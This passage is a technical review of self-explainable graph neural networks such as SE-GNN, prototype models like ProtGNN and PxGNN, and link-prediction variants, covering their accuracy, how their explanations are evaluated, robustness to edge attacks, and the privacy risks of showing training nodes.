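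SE-GNN's worst accuracy results appear in *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall and counts every class equally. SE-GNN scored 49.9 on Cora against 72.4 for GCN, 52.1 against 62.5 on Citeseer, and 28.9 against 67.5 on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science. A plain neural network that ignores the edges also scored higher than SE-GNN on all three, with 68.0, 63.8 and 69.2.

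These numbers come from a heavily altered SE-GNN. Han and colleagues kept the test nodes out of the training graph and held that a model in this inductive setting may not use training nodes when it makes predictions, so they let SE-GNN retrieve only from a store of five randomly chosen nodes per class. On Cora, that store has 35 papers, compared with about 540 in the training set. If they left $K$ at 25 or more, most of the store voted on every paper.

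The restriction seems unnecessary. Inductive testing requires the test nodes to be new, but a nearest-neighbour classifier can still keep its training nodes, which are as much a part of the model as its weights. The result does show that SE-GNN depends on a good choice of labelled nodes. Anyone who shrinks the retrieval set, for speed or privacy, should expect lower accuracy unless they choose the stored nodes more carefully than at random.

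### Where accuracy stands now

By 2026, many researchers were classifying papers with language models that read the text itself, whereas SE-GNN uses word features. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) compared the best results reported for these language models with those of methods that need little computation, using the same data splits. One such method, Correct & Smooth, adjusts the predictions of a linear classifier on word frequencies by spreading information along the edges.

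| Setting | Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | Best language-model method | 84.2 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| Few labels | Correct & Smooth | 82.0 | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Many labels | Best language-model method | 90.6 | – | 95.9 |
| Many labels | Correct & Smooth | 89.2 | – | 91.2 |

The number of labels matters more than the method, at least on Pubmed, where the best result is 15 points higher in the setting with more labels. With few labels, the best language-model result on Pubmed is only one point above the result Dai and Wang reported for SE-GNN in 2021. On Cora the difference is nearly four points. These comparisons are rough because the splits and text features differ. The Citeseer results can't be compared because Dai and Wang used only the largest connected part of that graph.

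Numbers from different papers can be even less comparable than these. Podstawski found that two papers report 94.2% and 81.8% for the same method, GraphGPT, on the same Pubmed split. The configurations may differ, but the two results tables don't show whether they do. Huang and colleagues' 84.4% for SE-GNN on Cora therefore doesn't show an improvement on the original 80.4%, and Han and colleagues' 49.9 doesn't refute that original figure.

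*What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) gives a more general estimate of how much accuracy voting loses. It compares a nearest-neighbour vote with a regularised linear classifier on the same embeddings of ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network with 40 subjects. On embeddings from a graph convolutional network with random, untrained weights, the vote was 66.8% accurate and the linear classifier 69.2%. After training with Deep Graph Infomax, a contrastive method, the vote was 63.1% accurate and the linear classifier 66.8%. The vote was therefore between two and four points less accurate, a slightly larger loss than GCN-K's on the small networks.

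In that test, the vote was also less accurate with contrastive training than with random weights. Deep Graph Infomax uses no labels and its loss differs from SE-GNN's, so the result doesn't directly apply to SE-GNN. But it is a reason to doubt that contrastive learning improves retrieval on every graph.

### Graphs whose linked nodes differ

All three of Dai and Wang's real datasets are citation networks, where linked papers usually share a topic. On graphs where linked nodes usually differ in class, using the edges can reduce accuracy. *Revealing the Pitfalls and Re-Evaluating the Advancement of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) reports results for a graph convolutional network and for a two-layer perceptron that ignores the edges. On roman-empire, a graph of words where fewer than 5% of the edges join nodes of the same class, the perceptron scored 66.0% and the graph network 48.9%. On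 Wisconsin, a small network of university web pages, the perceptron scored 93.9% and the graph network 75.5%. But on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles classified by traffic, the graph network scored higher, with 64.2% to the perceptron's 46.7%.

SE-GNN's accuracy on the usual benchmarks of this kind is unknown. *GnnXemplar* (2025) includes BA-Shapes among them, but Dai and Wang used it only to score explanations and did not report SE-GNN's node classification accuracy on it.

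Structure similarity can work even when adjacent nodes differ, because it compares the target's surroundings with those of a labelled node. If members of one class typically link to members of a particular other class, their local graphs will match well. The encoder's residual connection also helps by preserving each node's own features. However, an edge's embedding is the average of its two ends, which blurs the contrast that would identify an edge between classes, and the convolution mixes in vectors from nodes of other classes.

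The arXiv study partly tests nearest-neighbour voting where linked nodes mostly have different labels, because it also classifies the same papers by year of publication, and papers mostly cite work from other years. On the untrained embeddings, the vote and the linear classifier were both 39.7% accurate, so voting seems to work as well as the linear classifier in this case. It is still unknown whether SE-GNN's edge matching would too.

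### How good the retrieved nodes are

Accuracy measures the outcome of the vote. To measure the retrieval, Dai and Wang ranked the labelled nodes for each test node and calculated precision at $k$ for every $k$ from 1 to 8. Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ labelled nodes that belong to the test node's true class. On the three citation networks, SE-GNN had higher precision than MLP-K, GCN-K and GIN-K at every $k$, by what Dai and Wang call a large margin.

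The vote uses 25 to 50 nodes, and the rest of the list will inevitably look worse. On Pubmed, precision at 50 cannot exceed 40%.

Precision at $k$ also doesn't distinguish a good explanation from an arbitrary one. An encoder that collapsed each topic to a single point and put 80% of papers at the right point would score 80% at every $k$, even though the papers shown as explanations would be a random sample of the topic. Measuring similarity within a class requires a record of which nodes are really alike, and citation networks don't include one.

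### Syn-Cora

Dai and Wang built Syn-Cora to supply that record. They took the local graphs of 21 nodes from Cora, three per topic, as templates and made copies of each by adding varying amounts of noise to the features and edges. They then used randomly chosen links to attach all the copies to a separate piece of Cora. A node's true nearest labelled nodes are its counterparts in the other copies of the same template, and each edge's true match is its counterpart there. They labelled 30% of the nodes for training and tested on the remaining nodes in the copies.

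| Model | Classification accuracy | Edge-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-K | 93.8 | – |
| GCN-K | 94.8 | 25.1 |
| GIN-K | 94.6 | 18.2 |
| SE-GNN | 97.7 | 81.1 |

The four models hardly differ in accuracy, but GCN-K and GIN-K mostly pair the wrong edges. This is the paper's best evidence that a network can classify a node correctly without representing what makes it similar to another specific node.

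The 81.1% figure may not be a fair measure of SE-GNN, because its edge loss trains it on nearly the same task and the baselines had no such training. However, Dai and Wang reused the settings from Cora and did not tune the model to the artificial graph.

Two further experiments would help to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the match between training and test. One would train GCN-K with the same contrastive losses. The other would make the copies differ in ways the training never covers, such as by replacing words with synonyms or splitting one paper into two. Syn-Cora would still be easier than real data, because most of its targets have a labelled near-duplicate in the graph, while the most similar labelled paper in Cora may not be very similar.

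The version of Syn-Cora in Dai's released code differs from the one in the paper. Dai calls the difference slight and attributes it to random seeds, but the released graph has more nodes (1,895 against 1,677) and far fewer edges (2,769 against 4,610). SE-GNN classified every test node correctly on this version in all four reference runs, so classifiers can't usefully be compared on it. Edge-matching accuracy was between 79.9% and 85.4%, in line with the paper, so the matching result at least doesn't depend on the exact graph.

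### Random and adversarial edges

Real graphs contain wrong links, and someone who wants a particular outcome may add links deliberately. Dai and Wang tested both cases on Citeseer by altering up to 25% of the edges, either at random or with metattack, which picks the edge changes that most damage a classifier trained on the altered graph. At the higher rates, SE-GNN was much more accurate than GCN. With metattack at 25%, the gap was more than ten percentage points, and SE-GNN also outperformed Pro-GNN, which was designed to withstand such attacks.

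The random-noise result resembles the one on Syn-Cora, because SE-GNN's contrastive training already includes this kind of damage. The adversarial result is more impressive, since the attack doesn't choose edges at random. But metattack calculates its changes against a stand-in graph convolutional network (GCN), and they hurt GCN most because it is nearly the same model as the stand-in. An attacker who knew that the target was SE-GNN would choose other edges. An obvious choice would be edges that give a node the surroundings of a labelled node in the desired class, since structure similarity makes up half of the score.

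These tests also measure only accuracy. A model can still predict the right class while retrieving quite different papers, and that would be a failure too if the list of papers is its explanation.

### What the annotators rated

Dai and Wang asked 30 people to rate explanations from the three citation networks, at least 15 cases each. The averages were as follows.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
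|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-K | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.089 |
| GCN-K | 0.405 | 0.311 | 0.348 |
| GIN-K | 0.207 | 0.326 | 0.252 |
| SE-GNN | 0.763 | 0.733 | 0.674 |

The paper's rating scale, on which 0 means similar and 1 means dissimilar, is almost certainly a misprint, because Dai and Wang treat higher ratings as better. As printed, the scale would make SE-GNN by far the worst of the four. If the scale is reversed, 0.763 means that people judged the retrieved node similar to the target about three times in four.

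The paper does not give the number of ratings behind each average. Eleven of the twelve averages match multiples of 1/135 to three decimal places, which suggests 135 ratings per method and dataset. If so, chance would move an average by about 0.04, and SE-GNN's lead over GCN-K, which is at least 0.32 on every dataset, is far too large to be due to chance.

The annotators looked at drawings of two local graphs and did not read any papers. In each drawing, a node's colour showed its class, its position came from a two-dimensional projection of its features, and matching numbers marked the paired edges. Two drawings with the same colours in similar places look alike, so a method that retrieves nodes from the right class has an advantage before anyone considers the edges. The ratings show that SE-GNN's explanations are plausible in this format, but they do not show that the explanations are faithful.

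### Do similar examples help people decide?

A more demanding test is to give people a task and check whether the explanation improves their answers. The controlled studies described here use images and other non-graph data. *GnnXemplar* includes a user study on graphs, but it tests a different kind of explanation.

In 2021, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen published *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, a study with 320 lay people and 11 experts. Participants saw an image and a classifier's label for it, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the regions that influenced the classifier's output, and others saw the most similar training images. Overall, the heatmaps were no more effective than the similar images. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse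 than the classifier alone. The automatic scores that researchers use to rank heatmaps also correlated poorly with how well people did, so measures like the AUC on planted patterns may not show whether an explanation helps people.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Mohammad Reza Taesiri, Giang Nguyen and Anh Nguyen, 2022) describes image classifiers that use a method similar to edge matching. They pair patches of the new image with patches of training images and show the pairs. People found these explanations more useful than a plain list of nearest images and were better at rejecting the classifier's mistakes. This supports Dai and Wang's view that a similar example should come with an explanation of what makes it similar. The support is indirect, because anyone can see whether two birds' heads match, but a pair of matched citations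 means little to someone who hasn't read the four papers.

The main danger is that people accept a wrong prediction because its examples look convincing. In 2024, Nguyen, Valerie Chen and colleagues addressed this in *PCNN* by showing people the nearest images from several likely classes instead of only the predicted one. People then relied less on wrong predictions and made more accurate decisions. SE-GNN could easily do the same, because its vote often includes nodes from other classes. Showing the best of these beside the best from the predicted class would let readers see the alternatives.

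In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023), Valerie Chen, Q. Vera Liao, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Gagan Bansal studied how people use such examples. Their participants thought aloud while working on two prediction tasks. Explanations that highlighted features did not improve decisions and made people rely too much on the model. People did better with examples than with features, and with examples, people and model together did better than either alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to intuition, with people overriding the model when their knowledge of the task, the features or the model's limits gave them reason to.

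This suggests that similar examples help when people can judge the similarity for themselves. For citation networks, people would need to see titles and abstracts, which Dai and Wang's annotators never saw. Nobody has run the corresponding experiment with SE-GNN, although it would be simple. Researchers could show participants a paper and a predicted topic, with or without the nearest labelled papers, and count how often participants accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

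### Showing real training nodes

An explanation by nearest labelled nodes shows people part of the training data. This hardly matters when the nodes are published papers, but Dai and Wang give credit approval as an example of where people need interpretable predictions. There, the labelled nodes would be other customers, and an applicant who asked about a refusal would be shown people who had defaulted on loans. The matched edges would reveal still more, because they come from the labelled customer's local graph, which includes everyone within two links. Those people may not be labelled nodes, and may not know that they appear in anyone's explanation.

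Privacy researchers usually study membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) examines this risk for graph networks on Cora, Chameleon and Pubmed. SE-GNN reveals membership directly for any node it displays, because only labelled training nodes can appear in its list of nearest nodes.

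In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick studied what private information explanations leak. In an early version from 2019, they also studied explanations that list the training records with the most influence on a prediction, and recovered significant parts of the training set through repeated queries. Minorities and outliers were more exposed than others.

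The same should hold for SE-GNN, where the exposure depends on $K$ and the number of labelled nodes. At $K = 50$ on Pubmed, one explanation lists 50 of the 60 labelled papers. With 10,000 labelled customers and $K = 25$, revealing them all takes at least 400 explanations, and realistically many more, because some customers would appear repeatedly. Members of small classes have less protection. If a class has only five labelled customers, a well-trained model will show all five to nearly everyone it assigns to that class.

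Hiding names gives people little protection, because their features and links can still identify them. Removing those as well leaves the reader with only a list of labels and scores. A limited store like that of Han and colleagues would protect people better if the operator filled it with those who had agreed to be shown. The study's results suggest that this would reduce accuracy considerably with five random nodes per class, though nobody has tested a larger or better-chosen set.

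## Variants for links, whole graphs and prototypes

SE-GNN classifies a node by a vote among labelled nodes. Other models apply the idea to links or whole graphs, or replace the labelled examples with a few learned prototypes. All of these models use the examples or prototypes to make the prediction, but in some of them the prediction also depends on other factors.

### Predicting links from adjacent nodes

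Link prediction estimates whether two nodes should be joined, such as whether two people are likely to become friends. *Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduces ILP-GNN, which explains a predicted link using either node's existing neighbours. Suppose one person likes football, art and music, and another shares only the interest in music. Their profiles differ, but some of the first person's friends probably resemble the second person closely. ILP-GNN uses those friends to explain the link. They don't need labels, but they must already be neighbours, whereas SE-GNN's nearest labelled nodes can come from elsewhere in the graph.

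For a pair $v_i$ and $v_j$, the model scores each node $v_c$ adjacent to $v_i$ by its similarity to $v_j$:

$$s(v_c) = \alpha\, \tilde{S}_{cj} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{h}_c \cdot \mathbf{h}_j)$$

The embeddings $\mathbf{h}$ come from an encoder much like SE-GNN's, and the sigmoid maps their product to a value between 0 and 1. The structural term $\tilde{S}_{cj}$ is a rescaled personalised PageRank score. It reflects how often a random walk from $v_j$ ends at $v_c$ if it has a 5% chance of stopping at each step. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3.

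The model selects $K$ adjacent nodes, starting with any that are adjacent to both $v_i$ and $v_j$, and fills the remaining places by score. It averages the selected nodes' embeddings, with more weight on higher scores, to get a vector $\mathbf{m}_i$. After doing the same for $v_j$, it computes the probability of a link as the sigmoid of

$$(\mathbf{h}_i + \beta\mathbf{m}_i)\cdot(\mathbf{h}_j + \beta\mathbf{m}_j) = \mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j + \beta\,(\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}_j + \mathbf{m}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j) + \beta^2\,\mathbf{m}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}_j$$

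The prediction depends only partly on the selected nodes. The first term on the right-hand side does not include them, and $\mathbf{h}_i$ already contains information from every node adjacent to $v_i$, because the encoder includes a graph convolution. A pair can therefore get a high probability even if the nodes shown as the explanation contribute little. In SE-GNN, by contrast, only the retrieved nodes contribute labels to the prediction.

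Training counters this with two penalties. For each true link, the model also computes a probability using $K$ randomly chosen adjacent nodes, and the first penalty applies unless the selected nodes give a probability at least 0.5 higher. For pairs without a link, the second penalty lowers the scores of the selected nodes.

On sparse graphs, a node often has few neighbours to select from. Zhu and colleagues found that $K$ from 2 to 4 generally worked well on Cora and Citeseer. They trained on 85% of Cora's links, which leaves a paper with about 3.3 adjacent papers on average, so at $K = 4$ the explanation for a typical paper lists all of them. The first penalty also requires $K$ unselected nodes, so at $K = 4$ it can apply only to papers with at least eight adjacent papers.

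ILP-GNN had the highest AUC for telling links from non-links on all five real-world graphs. It led the next best model by 0.8 points on Cora, 1.7 on Citeseer and less than 0.4 on the other three, so the explanations at least did not reduce accuracy.

To test the explanations, Zhu and colleagues deleted up to four of the highest-scoring adjacent nodes at each end of a pair. The AUC fell further for ILP-GNN than for two other models that weight adjacent nodes. ILP-GNN's training penalty prepares it for almost exactly this test, while the other two models had no such preparation. This advantage is fair, since the penalty is meant to make predictions depend on the nodes shown, but the result may be due more to the penalty than to the way ILP-GNN scores nodes.

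ILP-GNN was also tested on three artificial graphs, generated with a record of which adjacent nodes were responsible for each link. Its top-ranked node was correct 49.7% of the time on the sparsest graph, 81.3% on the middle one and 79.1% on the densest. GNNExplainer scored 24.5%, 27.2% and 29.9%, and on the sparsest graph it did worse than picking at random. However, the generator creates links by nearly the same rule that ILP-GNN assumes, which is that a node tends to link to another whose adjacent nodes it resembles. The network that GNNExplainer was explaining may have predicted the links in some other way. A graph attention network came within 1.4 points of ILP-GNN's AUC on all three graphs, although its own top-ranked node was correct at most 34% of the time.

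### Predicting whether a link is positive or negative

Some networks have negative links for distrust as well as positive links for trust. *Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SE-SGformer, which predicts the sign of a link. Its encoder is a transformer, so each node's embedding can draw on every other node directly. Training places positively linked nodes close together and negatively linked ones far apart.

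To predict the sign of a link from $v_i$ to $v_j$, the model finds the $K$ nearest nodes among those with positive links to $v_i$, and takes the median of their distances, $d_p$. It also finds the $K$ farthest nodes among those with negative links to $v_i$, and takes the median of their distances, $d_n$. The model predicts a positive link if the distance between $v_i$ and $v_j$ is closer to $d_p$ than to $d_n$, and a negative link otherwise. The two lists of nodes serve as the explanation for the prediction.

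If the medians are 2 and 8, the rule is a threshold at 5, so a node at distance 4 gets a positive link. The model never compares $v_j$ with the listed nodes, so replacing them all with different nodes at the same distances would not change the prediction. $v_j$ could lie on the opposite side of $v_i$ from all the people whom $v_i$ trusts, even though a reader would naturally take the explanation to mean that $v_j$ resembles them.

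Li and colleagues set $K$ to 40 because they reasoned that a node typically has many positive links. By their counts, the average node has fewer than 40 positive links in all eight of their datasets, from about 6 on Bitcoin-Alpha, a trading site where users rate each other, to about 34 on the review site Epinions. So for many nodes, the "$K$ nearest" are all of their positively linked nodes.

Negative links are much rarer than positive ones, and over 80% of Bitcoin-Alpha's users have none. The model infers more using random walks that change sign at every negative link, so an enemy's enemy tends to count as a friend. An explanation may therefore list dozens of people whom a user supposedly distrusts but has never rated. Anyone displaying these explanations should mark which negative links are inferred.

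SE-SGformer was more accurate than six other models on six of the eight datasets. It was less accurate than SGCN, a graph convolutional network for signed links, by 14 points on Epinions and by 6 on KuaiRand, a dataset from a video app. The last column of the table gives the share of links with the more common sign, calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | SE-SGformer | Best other model | Always predicting the more common sign |
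|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-music | 79.2 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| Epinions | 72.8 | 87.0 | 72.8 |
| KuaiRand | 56.9 | 62.9 | 55.7 |
| KuaiRec | 85.6 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| WikiRfa | 80.0 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| WikiElec | 80.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 90.0 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 89.9 | 88.0 | 93.6 |

If the test links have the same mix of signs as the full datasets, SE-SGformer is at most about two points more accurate than always guessing the more common sign, and on Bitcoin-Alpha it is nearly four points less accurate. On Epinions, KuaiRec and Bitcoin-OTC the two accuracies differ by at most 0.1 points, which suggests that the model may be predicting the same sign for nearly every link. The share of links with the rarer sign that the model identifies would show whether it is. Most of the other models do no better when compared with the same constant guess. SGCN's result on Epinions is the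 clear exception, so the signs there are predictable and SE-SGformer misses much of what predicts them.

Li and colleagues evaluate the explanations by precision at 40, the share of the listed nodes that belong to the correct explanation. SE-SGformer scored 75.2% on Bitcoin-OTC, 94.5% on Bitcoin-Alpha and 76.1% on Amazon-music, while the other models scored between 51% and 62%. Li and colleagues constructed the "correct" explanation for each node by loading node embeddings and taking the $k$ nearest and $k$ farthest nodes, not from any record of why people trust each other. The score therefore measures whether positively linked nodes are close in the embedding space and negatively linked ones distant. This is a reasonable check on the encoder, but it does not show whether the listed nodes explain the sign of a link.

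### Classifying whole graphs without redundant examples

In molecule classification, the examples are labelled molecules, each with one embedding for the whole graph. *GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph network (GIN) in the usual way and then replaces its final layer. Like GCN-K, it uses examples for prediction but not for training.

For each new graph, the method retrieves the 50 training graphs with the nearest embeddings. It doesn't let all 50 vote. Instead, non-negative kernel regression finds the mixture of candidates that best reproduces the new graph's embedding. The weights $\theta_i$ are the solution to

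$$\min_{\theta \geq 0}\; 1 - 2\sum_i \theta_i\, k_i + \sum_{i,j} \theta_i\,\theta_j\, K_{ij}$$

where $k_i$ is the similarity of candidate $i$ to the new graph, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of candidates $i$ and $j$ to each other. Both come from a kernel, a similarity function that behaves like an inner product and here equals 1 for identical items. The first sum rewards weight on candidates that resemble the new graph, while the second penalises weight on candidates that resemble each other. Many weights end up at exactly zero. The rest, divided by their total, are the candidates' shares of the vote.

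With two candidates, the less similar one keeps a positive weight only if

$$k_2 > K_{12}\,k_1$$

Suppose $k_1 = 0.9$ and $k_2 = 0.8$. If the candidates are near-copies, with $K_{12} = 0.95$, the second gets no weight because its similarity would have to exceed 0.855. If $K_{12} = 0.5$, the threshold falls to 0.45, and the two candidates get 59% and 41% of the vote.

Removing redundancy can change the predicted class. For example, suppose three identical training graphs of class X each have a similarity of 0.8 to the new graph, and one graph of class Y has a similarity of 0.85. X wins an ordinary vote by three to one. The regression gives the three copies together only the weight that one would get alone. If the X and Y graphs have a similarity of 0.3 to each other, Y wins with 53% of the weight.

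This is an improvement if someone entered the same molecule three times, because it should count only once. But if molecules of this kind are common and usually belong to class X, their number is evidence, and the regression doesn't use it.

The regression gives the reader a shorter and more varied list than a plain vote would, but readers can't assume that a missing graph is dissimilar. Even the second most similar graph may drop out if it closely resembles the first. Bolević and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 candidates usually keep a positive weight, so it is unclear how short the lists are.

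Bolević and colleagues tested the method on NCI1, a standard collection of chemical compounds, with each atom's number of bonds as its only feature. At the checkpoint with the best validation score, the regression was consistently more accurate than the original final layer, for example by 0.827 to 0.779 at epoch 90. At the last training snapshot, it was generally less accurate. They conclude that the method is sensitive to the quality of the embeddings. This is plausible, since the regression, unlike a trained final layer, can't compensate for distorted distances.

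The experiment covers one dataset and one kind of network, and it does not compare against an ordinary vote among the same 50 graphs. The gain at the best checkpoint could therefore come from using examples at all rather than from removing the redundant ones.

SE-GNN could apply the regression to its node similarities, which form a valid kernel if they are cosines. Its overall similarity would need changes, because a kernel must be symmetric and structure similarity is not.

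### Prototypes from real subgraphs

A model can also compare the input with a few representatives of each class instead of searching all the labelled examples. In the most common version, described in the survey *Graph Foundation Models* (2025), the model averages the embeddings of the labelled nodes in each class and assigns a new node to the class with the closest average. On Pubmed, this would replace 60 labelled papers with three vectors.

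An average has two drawbacks as an explanation. If a topic contains several distinct groups of papers, the average may not resemble any of them. The average is also only a vector, so it has no words or citations for a person to read.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *ProtGNN*, address both drawbacks. Their model learns several prototype vectors per class and compares each prototype $\mathbf{p}_k$ with the embedding $\mathbf{h}$ of the input graph:

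$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{p}_k, \mathbf{h}) = \ln \frac{\lVert \mathbf{p}_k - \mathbf{h} \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert \mathbf{p}_k - \mathbf{h} \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the result finite. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the similarity is 9.2 at distance zero, 0.69 at a squared distance of 1, and 0.10 at a squared distance of 10, so only close prototypes score highly. A final layer uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of the scores for each class, and a softmax converts these sums into probabilities. Every prototype contributes to every prediction, whereas SE-GNN uses only the top $K$ examples.

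To make the prototypes readable, training periodically replaces each one with the embedding of a similar subgraph from a real training graph of the same class. Monte Carlo tree search finds this subgraph by removing nodes from a training graph step by step, mostly exploring the most promising removals. Users then see a fragment of a real molecule beside each similarity score. An extended version, ProtGNN+, also marks the part of the input most similar to each prototype, much as edge matching does in SE-GNN.

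In *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, Dai and Wang object that the search makes training slow and that a fragment of one training graph may not be the best representative of a class. Their proposed model, PxGNN, generates its prototypes instead.

### Generated prototypes

PxGNN represents a prototype as a small set of node embeddings, which a generator turns into a graph. One part of the generator produces features for each node, and another uses those features to estimate the probability of a link between each pair of nodes. To make the generated graphs realistic, the generator is also trained to reconstruct real graphs from their embeddings.

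Each prototype starts from a real graph. After the encoder's initial training, the procedure clusters the graphs predicted to be in each class and picks the one closest to the centre of each cluster. The node embeddings of that graph become the prototype's starting values, and further training adjusts them, with a penalty for moving far from those values. A link that was present in the starting graph stays if its probability is above 0.2, while a new link needs a probability above 0.8. Without these thresholds, every node would be linked to every other.

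PxGNN encodes the prototype graphs with the same network as the input and predicts by a vote of the most similar prototypes, using the same softmax weights as SE-GNN. Dai and Wang tried two to six prototypes per class and set the number that vote equal to the number per class. All the votes can therefore come from one class, which is impossible for SE-GNN on Pubmed at $K = 25$ or more. PxGNN also has few enough prototypes to include them all in the training loss, so it doesn't need SE-GNN's sampling.

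Node classification works the same way, with the target's local graph as the input. The table shows accuracy on two citation networks, MUTAG (188 molecules classified by whether they cause mutations) and Graph-SST2 (sentences represented as graphs of words and classified by sentiment).

| Model | Cora | Pubmed | MUTAG | Graph-SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| SE-GNN | 80.3 | 79.2 | – | – |
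| ProtGNN | 75.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| PxGNN | 82.0 | 79.5 | 87.1 | 87.6 |

A few prototypes per class can apparently match a vote among dozens of labelled papers. ProtGNN's low scores on the citation networks are weaker evidence against using real subgraphs as prototypes than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues designed it for whole graphs and it was Dai and Wang who adapted it to nodes. On the two collections of whole graphs, ProtGNN scores within two points of GCN, which roughly agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that it is about as accurate as ordinary networks.

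### Short lists and invented examples

Prototypes make explanations much shorter. With six per class, PxGNN has 18 prototypes for Pubmed and 42 for Cora, and a reader could study all of them once and then follow any prediction. With SE-GNN, the reader has to go through a list of 25 to 50 papers for each target. Prediction also takes less computation. After encoding a Cora paper's local graph, PxGNN compares one vector with at most 42 others, whereas SE-GNN needed 224,000 edge comparisons in the earlier example.

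Prototype explanations lose detail about the individual case. Two very different papers on reinforcement learning may get the same few prototypes as their explanation. An unusual paper may have one close counterpart among the labelled papers, which SE-GNN could retrieve, but training prototypes to represent the whole class is unlikely to produce one for it. More prototypes help only up to a point. As the number per class rose from two to six, PxGNN's accuracy improved and then levelled off, and the prototypes eventually started to duplicate each other.

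Readers also can't look up generated prototypes. A reader who doubts a retrieved paper's label can check it against the title, abstract and authors, but a generated paper has none of these. On Cora and Pubmed it doesn't have words either, because Dai and Wang compressed the word features into a smaller set of combined features before training. The generator produces values for the combined features, and translating them back into words would give only an approximate list. The method suits molecules better because a chemist can read a drawing of atoms and bonds. PxGNN's published prototype for mutagenic molecules shows a carbon ring with a nitro group, a known cause of mutations.

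Dai and Wang measured the quality of prototypes partly by how confidently a separately trained network assigned them to their class. On Cora, the average confidence was 98.4% for PxGNN, 93.3% for the labelled nodes that SE-GNN retrieved most often, and 41.7% for ProtGNN. They also grouped all the nodes around their nearest prototypes and calculated the silhouette score, which measures how tight and well separated the groups are on a scale from −1 to 1. PxGNN scored 0.228, SE-GNN 0.097 and ProtGNN 0.083.

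Neither measure checks whether a prototype is realistic. A network may well be most confident about an exaggerated example, such as a paper that contains every typical word of its topic and cites nothing outside it. Few real papers are like this, so the confidence score gives generated prototypes an advantage for being unlike the data. The comparison on BA-Shapes is more informative because the right pattern is known. There, PxGNN's prototypes were 0.105 from the planted house in an embedding space, compared with 0.364 for the better of two post-hoc methods.

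Generated examples are useful when the training data describe people, as in credit approval, because showing a generated customer exposes less personal information than showing a real one. They don't guarantee privacy, since each prototype in PxGNN starts as a real example and the penalty keeps it close to that example.

### Later designs

Newer models are mostly designed to find better subgraphs or avoid searching for them. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) describes several of these models. PGIB learns its prototypes under an information bottleneck, which favours keeping only the parts of a graph that help predict its class. GIP merges groups of nodes into a coarser graph and compares that with its prototypes, so it can represent patterns that span the whole graph.

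GraphOracle, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, returns to real examples without the tree search. It collects subgraphs in advance by taking random walks of nine or ten steps from the nodes with the most links. The model then describes each input graph by its similarity to every collected subgraph:

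$$\psi(\mathbf{z}_G, \mathbf{z}_S) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{z}_G - \mathbf{z}_S \rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_G$ and $\mathbf{z}_S$ are the embeddings of the graph and the subgraph, and $\theta$ is fixed at 1. Fully connected layers turn the list of similarities into a prediction. An extra loss term favours subgraphs that clearly indicate one class. Liu and colleagues report training speed-ups of up to 12.76 times. On MUTAG, the top subgraph for the mutagenic class was the nitro group. ProtGNN's top prototype did not capture this group.

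GraphOracle explains a class by ranking the subgraphs according to their weights in the last layer. This would be exact with only one layer, but Liu and colleagues use two. The first layer can mix all the similarities, so the tenth input to the last layer need not correspond to the tenth subgraph. The ranking could therefore place the wrong subgraphs at the top, even though the similarities determine the prediction.

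Another approach uses no examples. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) introduces a model that first detects concepts in a graph, each corresponding to a kind of subgraph, and then predicts the class with a soft logical rule over those concepts. For molecules, human evaluators found that the concepts agreed well with chemical knowledge. Unlike a list of similar molecules, a rule can show directly that two patterns matter only in combination, but it doesn't provide a particular known molecule as a precedent.

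## Similar nodes as explanations of a separately trained network

SE-GNN and most of its variants need training designed for them. Someone who already has a trained graph network can still explain its predictions by computing embeddings for the target and all the labelled nodes, then listing the labelled nodes whose embeddings are closest to the target's. The list looks just like SE-GNN's, but it is a post-hoc explanation because the network didn't use it to make the prediction.

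### Lists that the prediction does not depend on

The output layer of an ordinary network computes a score for each class by multiplying a node's embedding by learned weights, without looking up any labelled nodes. Removing half of the labelled nodes from the retrieval set would therefore change many of the lists of similar nodes given as explanations, but it would not change any predictions.

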